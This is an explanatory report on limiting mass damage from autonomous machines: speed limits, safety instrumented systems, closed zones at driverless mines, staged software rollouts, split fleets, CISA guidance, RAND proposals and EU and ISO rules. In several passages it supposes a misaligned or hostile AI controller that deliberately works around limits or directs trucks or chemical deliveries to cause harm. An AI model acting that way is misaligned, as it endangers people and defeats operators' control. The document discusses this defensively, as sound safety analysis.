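Limiting a machine's speed and force limits the damage it can do. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a haul truck that can't exceed 30 km/h carries at most a quarter of the energy it would have at 60 km/h, and needs only about a quarter of the distance to brake. The limit helps equally against a malfunction, an intruder and a misaligned AI, as long as none of them can change it. If it is only a setting in the fleet controller, anyone who takes over the controller can raise it. A smaller motor or a mechanical governor is harder to defeat, because someone would have to alter it by hand on each machine.

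Low speed gives less protection when the machine is very heavy. A 600-tonne truck crawling at 5 km/h has as much kinetic energy as a 2.5-tonne car at 77 km/h. Speed limits also cost money. If a truck spends two-thirds of each trip driving, halving its speed makes the trip two-thirds longer, and the mine needs two-thirds more trucks to move the same amount of ore.

Vermeer and colleagues apply the same idea to a robot's other capabilities. They borrow the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, which allows a system only the features its task requires. For example, a robot that never picks anything up should have no hands. Anyone who wants to add a capability should have to justify it.

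This principle makes good sense for cleaning and delivery robots. It helps less with the machines that could do the most damage, because their jobs usually require the dangerous capability. A haul truck has to be heavy, and a valve controller has to open valves. Following the principle may also raise costs, since one general-purpose robot that can do a hundred jobs may be cheaper to make than a hundred specialised ones.

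### Safety systems that overrule the controller

A chemical plant's safety instrumented system has its own sensors, valves and simple computer. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit, the system shuts off the supply, whether a software error, an intruder or an AI raised the pressure.

IEC 61508 grades safety systems by how often they fail when needed. A system at the second of its four levels may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times. If a plant's main controller lets the pressure get too high once a year, the safety system would fail to prevent an accident once every 100 to 1,000 years. Across 1,000 similar plants, that would still mean one to ten accidents a year.

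The calculation assumes that whatever disrupts the controller does not also affect the safety system. But in 2017 attackers planted malware called Triton in the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controller and the safety system therefore need separate networks, passwords and maintenance laptops. A physical key switch can also block changes to the safety program until someone turns it.

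Even an intact safety system acts only on the dangers its designers listed. One that monitors the pressure in a tank will not react to a truck driving towards the tank. Safety systems also protect the plant and its neighbours by shutting the process down, which does not help people who depend on the product. If many plants shut down at the same fixed limit, one disturbance could stop them all at once, as happened with California's solar inverters.

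### Closed zones at driverless mines

A third kind of barrier keeps people and machines apart. Mines with driverless trucks have used it for more than ten years, so it has a longer record than most. Other vehicles may enter the trucks' zone only if they carry equipment that broadcasts their position. Their drivers see each truck's reserved path on a screen, and a truck brakes if another vehicle crosses its path.

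Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, examined 53 summaries of incidents involving driverless haul trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a vehicle with a driver entered a truck's reserved path, and the vehicles collided in seven of those cases. In another ten incidents, trucks lost their grip on wet roads.

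*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state safety regulator WorkSafe WA, describes one of the collisions. On a night shift, the control room sent a truck into a right turn at an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen but was not fully aware of the truck's intended path, and the truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The water cart's driver had minor injuries.

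In another case, nobody was hurt but the misunderstanding was more serious. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, two driverless trucks stopped when a communications trailer failed. The trucks still had contact and had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, but staff thought the trucks themselves had lost contact and couldn't move. Staff deactivated the other vehicles while two workers were walking up to the trucks. This removed the reason for the stop, so the trucks sounded their horns and drove forward. One worker got into a cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. WorkSafe WA afterwards told mines to define the states in which people may safely approach a truck, and to make those states recognisable in the field.

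In both cases, the people on the ground and the control system had different information about what was safe. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues give other examples. Crews in light vehicles sometimes forgot to lock an area electronically, and driverless trucks drove in. Someone entered the wrong boundary for a driverless drill, which then crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. They called the control room, and the driverless drill stopped about 15 metres from a drill with an operator. In New South Wales, a semi-autonomous dozer hit an excavator working in a zone meant to keep the two apart. According to NSW Resources' *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator*, piled-up material had blocked the excavator operator's view of the dozers, and a conversation with the dozers' operator had not established where all the dozers were.

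People also ignore zones they know about. One driver of a light vehicle failed to give way to a driverless truck and passed less than 10 metres in front of it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop. It did, but it might not have on a wet road. This also happens without automation. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes supervisors who assumed a controlled area was safe, drove in without following the entry procedure, and collided with a haul truck.

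### Are driverless trucks safer than trucks with drivers?

The clearest benefit is that nobody is in the truck's cab. Bickson (2022), in *Haul truck safety research*, classifies 54 American haul-truck accidents from 2005 to 2021. In 21, the truck had trouble with a berm, the earth bank along the edge of a haul road, and another 12 happened at dump points. The truck's own driver is usually the person most at risk in such accidents. Only 13 involved pedestrians or other vehicles, the kind of accident a closed zone is meant to prevent.

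Collisions between haul trucks also show the benefit of having nobody in the cab. On 6 July 2026 a driver died at the Morenci copper mine in Arizona when his truck collided with another, according to a preliminary notice from the US mine safety regulator (MSHA's *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026)). When two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain in March 2019 at Jimblebar, an Australian iron ore mine owned by BHP, nobody was in either cab (Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*). *Not so autonomous* reports that a month earlier, a driverless truck at a Fortescue mine had reversed into a parked one after a wi-fi outage.

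The evidence on accident rates is weaker. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) covers 998 truck incidents at one mine in Western Australia as it switched to driverless trucks. Trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 10 percent fewer. The most common hazard also changed, from drivers' lack of awareness to the condition of the road.

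Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify the mine as Jimblebar and take a more favourable figure from the same study, a fall of more than 90 percent in the site's overall incident rate. Switching to trucks that have 10 percent fewer incidents can't produce such a fall. Either the driverless trucks improved greatly during the period or something else changed, perhaps the way staff reported incidents. Pascoe and colleagues found that staff had classed many of the driverless incidents as financial instead of safety matters, so a search for safety incidents alone would have missed them. The count also gives a driver's strained back the same weight as a collision.

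BHP says its Jimblebar mine, which uses driverless trucks, had 75 percent fewer collisions than its mines without them (AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*). The reduction is plausible, but the mines may also differ in their roads, traffic and age. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues report in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* that a union at BHP's mine in Chile objected after one driverless truck hit a mechanical shovel and another overturned. The union reported no injuries, and BHP said nobody was exposed in the collision with the shovel. But the union's leader pointed out that people still work near the trucks, for example to maintain the roads.

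Driverless trucks in closed zones are probably safer for the people at a mine than trucks with drivers, but this is little evidence about the risk of mass damage. Each of the accidents described here involved one or two trucks and a fleet controller that was working to keep them in their zone. A boundary that existed only in the controller's map would be useless if the controller were faulty or hostile, whereas pit walls, earth banks and several kilometres of empty land would still impede the trucks. These physical obstacles therefore matter more than electronic ones for protecting a town or a fuel store.

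### Releasing an update to a few machines first

Suppose an operator divides 1,000 machines into 20 groups of 50 and updates one group a day. If staff catch a flaw before the third group is updated, it has reached 100 machines. If the flaw shows only 30 days after the first update, all 1,000 machines have had it for over a week.

Most flaws lie somewhere between. After *n* days, for *n* up to 20, the updated machines have together worked

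*50 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 25n(n + 1)*

machine-days, where a machine-day is one machine working for one day. Dividing this by how rarely the flaw causes trouble gives the expected number of incidents so far. The table shows when that number reaches one.

| The flaw causes one incident in | First incident expected by | Machines with the flaw by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 machine-days | Day 2 | 100 |
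| 1,000 machine-days | Day 6 | 300 |
| 5,000 machine-days | Day 14 | 700 |
| 10,000 machine-days | Day 20 | 1,000 |

Staging therefore works well against frequent faults but poorly against rare ones, which can still be severe. For example, the first known event involving Waymo's school-bus flaw came 33 days after the software's release, so a 20-day rollout would have ended 13 days before it.

An operator could run the new software on only the first group for five weeks. The 30-day flaw would then reach only 50 machines, but the last group would wait nearly eight weeks for the update. Such a delay hardly matters for a new feature, but it is serious for a security fix because attackers may already know about the weakness. Even at one group a day, the average machine would wait nine and a half days for the fix. Operators may need a faster schedule for urgent fixes and have to accept a higher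 risk that the fix itself is faulty.

If all 50 machines in the first group work at one dry mine, a fault that appears only in rain won't show up. Taking a few machines from every site tests more conditions, but it also exposes every site to any flaw on the first day.

Mines also run their own tests on updates before installing them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say that this takes considerable effort, partly because manufacturers tell the mines little about what has changed. A mine that knew an update affected only the braking software could focus its tests on braking.

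Staging updates has some value even against attackers patient enough to wait out a trial. It slows down anyone who has to go through the update system, unless they can also change the schedule.

### Smaller groups and different suppliers

Dividing a fleet among separate controllers limits how many machines one wrong command can reach, but it doesn't reduce the average damage. Suppose each controller gives an order that destroys all its machines once every ten years on average. If one controller runs 1,000 machines, the operator loses all 1,000 about once a decade. If 20 controllers run 50 machines each, the operator loses 50 machines about twice a year. The average loss is 100 machines a year in both cases.

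Splitting is still worthwhile if one large failure would do much more harm than 20 small ones. Suppose the machines are batteries supplying a power grid, in 20 groups of 200 MW each. A grid with 1,000 MW of reserve can lose one group twice a year without trouble, but would probably black out if it lost all 4,000 MW at once.

The groups must not share a weakness, such as one password that opens all 20 controllers. Splitting the fleet also creates borders between groups, and these should run where traffic doesn't cross. When trucks from two groups use the same ramp, neither controller has the other's planned routes, which recreates the problem of the water cart.

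Buying the groups from different suppliers reduces the number of flaws they share, although some usually remain. But it can also increase the risk. Suppose intruders have a 1 percent chance each year of breaking into any one supplier's system, independently of the others. With two suppliers, the chance that they break into both in the same year is only 0.01 percent, but the chance that they break into at least one is almost 2 percent. Having two suppliers is therefore safer for a region that needs at least half of its delivery vehicles to keep running, but more dangerous for a chemical plant where either supplier's equipment could release the gas.

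### Advice on AI in operational technology

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (OT). The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and can invent plausible but false information and pass it to staff.

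They don't advise against all AI in industry. Predictive models that spot a worn bearing or forecast maintenance already work close to the machines, while language models mostly help with office tasks. For AI near the machines, the agencies recommend that operators

- limit direct control by AI unless a person is involved in the decision;
- set thresholds at which the plant goes back to ordinary automation or manual control;
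- send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection into the plant;
- test it on separate equipment before using it in production;
- keep staff in practice at running the plant without it.

They also want suppliers to tell operators which products contain AI, warn them if the AI turns out to give bad advice, and let them switch it off. Suppliers should also provide a list of their software's components. An operator with two suppliers could compare the lists to find out how different the products really are.

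The advice is sensible, but safety decisions can be hard to separate from other decisions. A language model that only schedules trucks has no formal safety role, but it affects how close together they drive, and a bad schedule could send 50 of them to the same ramp in the rain.

Relying on a person in the loop also has limits. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators may also be overworked. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a controller who said that each person in the control room looked after an average of about 25 trucks, and a researcher who saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. An overworked operator may approve an AI's suggestions without much thought.

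The guidance covers AI that is unreliable, out of date or open to attack. Its list of risks does not include an AI that deliberately works around its limits, although some of its measures would help against that too, especially those that don't depend on the AI's cooperation. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing.

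### RAND's three layers and what they cost

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their proposals for robots in a pyramid of three layers. The bottom layer is safe design, which includes reliable software and robots that fail gently. The middle layer is security against hackers and people who physically tamper with the machine. The top layer is law, including liability, compulsory standards and bans. The layers are in this order because a law can't make up for a badly designed machine, but designers and security staff may need the law to make them do their work.

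Several of the rules they suggest would limit how far a failure could spread:

- Robots would have receivers for radio signals that tell them to stay away from places such as refineries and fuel depots.
- Robots would announce their position and status to people and other machines nearby.
- An AGI could not write or install a robot's control software unless a person authorised and supervised it.
- Civilian robots could not carry weapons.
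- Fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials would be illegal unless their benefits justified the extreme risk.

The first two measures would work well against a lost drone or a malfunctioning delivery robot, but much less well against a hijacked machine, because whoever controls its software could make it ignore the signal or broadcast a false position. The last measure could be the most effective, because the worst industrial disasters have come from hazardous materials and stored water, not from moving machines. If a person had to approve each delivery of a toxic chemical, an AI in charge of the factory and the trucks could not deliver the chemical on its own.

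Vermeer and colleagues would make the rules depend on the setting. Vacuuming robots could work in most homes and offices with little regulation, but not in a military command centre. The researchers think few, if any, restrictions on combinations of capabilities would avoid making the economy less competitive, because the capabilities that make a robot useful often make it dangerous too.

They nevertheless want governments to act before the robots are common, while designs are still cheap to change. But nobody can yet tell which restrictions will be worth their cost. Banning robot hands that nobody needs would cost almost nothing, while banning general-purpose robots could mean losing a large economic benefit to prevent an attack that might never happen. The cheaper measures, such as better security and separate controllers, are easier to justify because they also protect against ordinary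 faults and criminals.

### What law and standards require of each machine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Machines that manufacturers place on the EU market before then must meet the old directive, so many existing fleets will run under the old rules for years.

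Under the regulation's new requirements, an autonomous mobile machine must be able to send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it (*The new machinery regulation is published*, by the farm machinery association CEMA). To keep its movements safe, it may work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles nearby. Manufacturers must also protect safety functions against accidental or deliberate corruption. If a safety function depends on machine learning that changes its own behaviour, an independent body must assess it before sale.

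International standards are more detailed. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, including those that share a workspace with people. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as warehouse pallet carriers, and ISO 17757 covers autonomous mining and earth-moving machines. Manufacturers can choose whether to follow these standards unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the existing guidance for driverless mines, including the ISO standard, includes too little on how people and machines work together. The water cart collision supports their view, since the driver had a working screen and still didn't realise where the truck was going.

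Nearly all these rules are written for a single machine and the people near it. For example, an assessor can check whether one warehouse truck detects a person and stops in time. The Machinery Regulation treats machines as one "assembly" if they work together as an integral whole, which might cover the trucks and controller at one site. That definition would not cover trucks of the same model at 200 separate sites, even if one update from the manufacturer could reach them all.

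ISO 17757 comes closer to addressing a fleet, because it covers the control system and communications as well as the machine. But neither it nor the others limit how many machines may depend on one controller, or how many may receive an update on the same day. If an assessor approves a design with a hidden flaw, the manufacturer can sell thousands of copies that all meet the rules. A regulator could add such limits, for example by requiring a manufacturer to update no more than a tenth of its machines before a waiting period ends.
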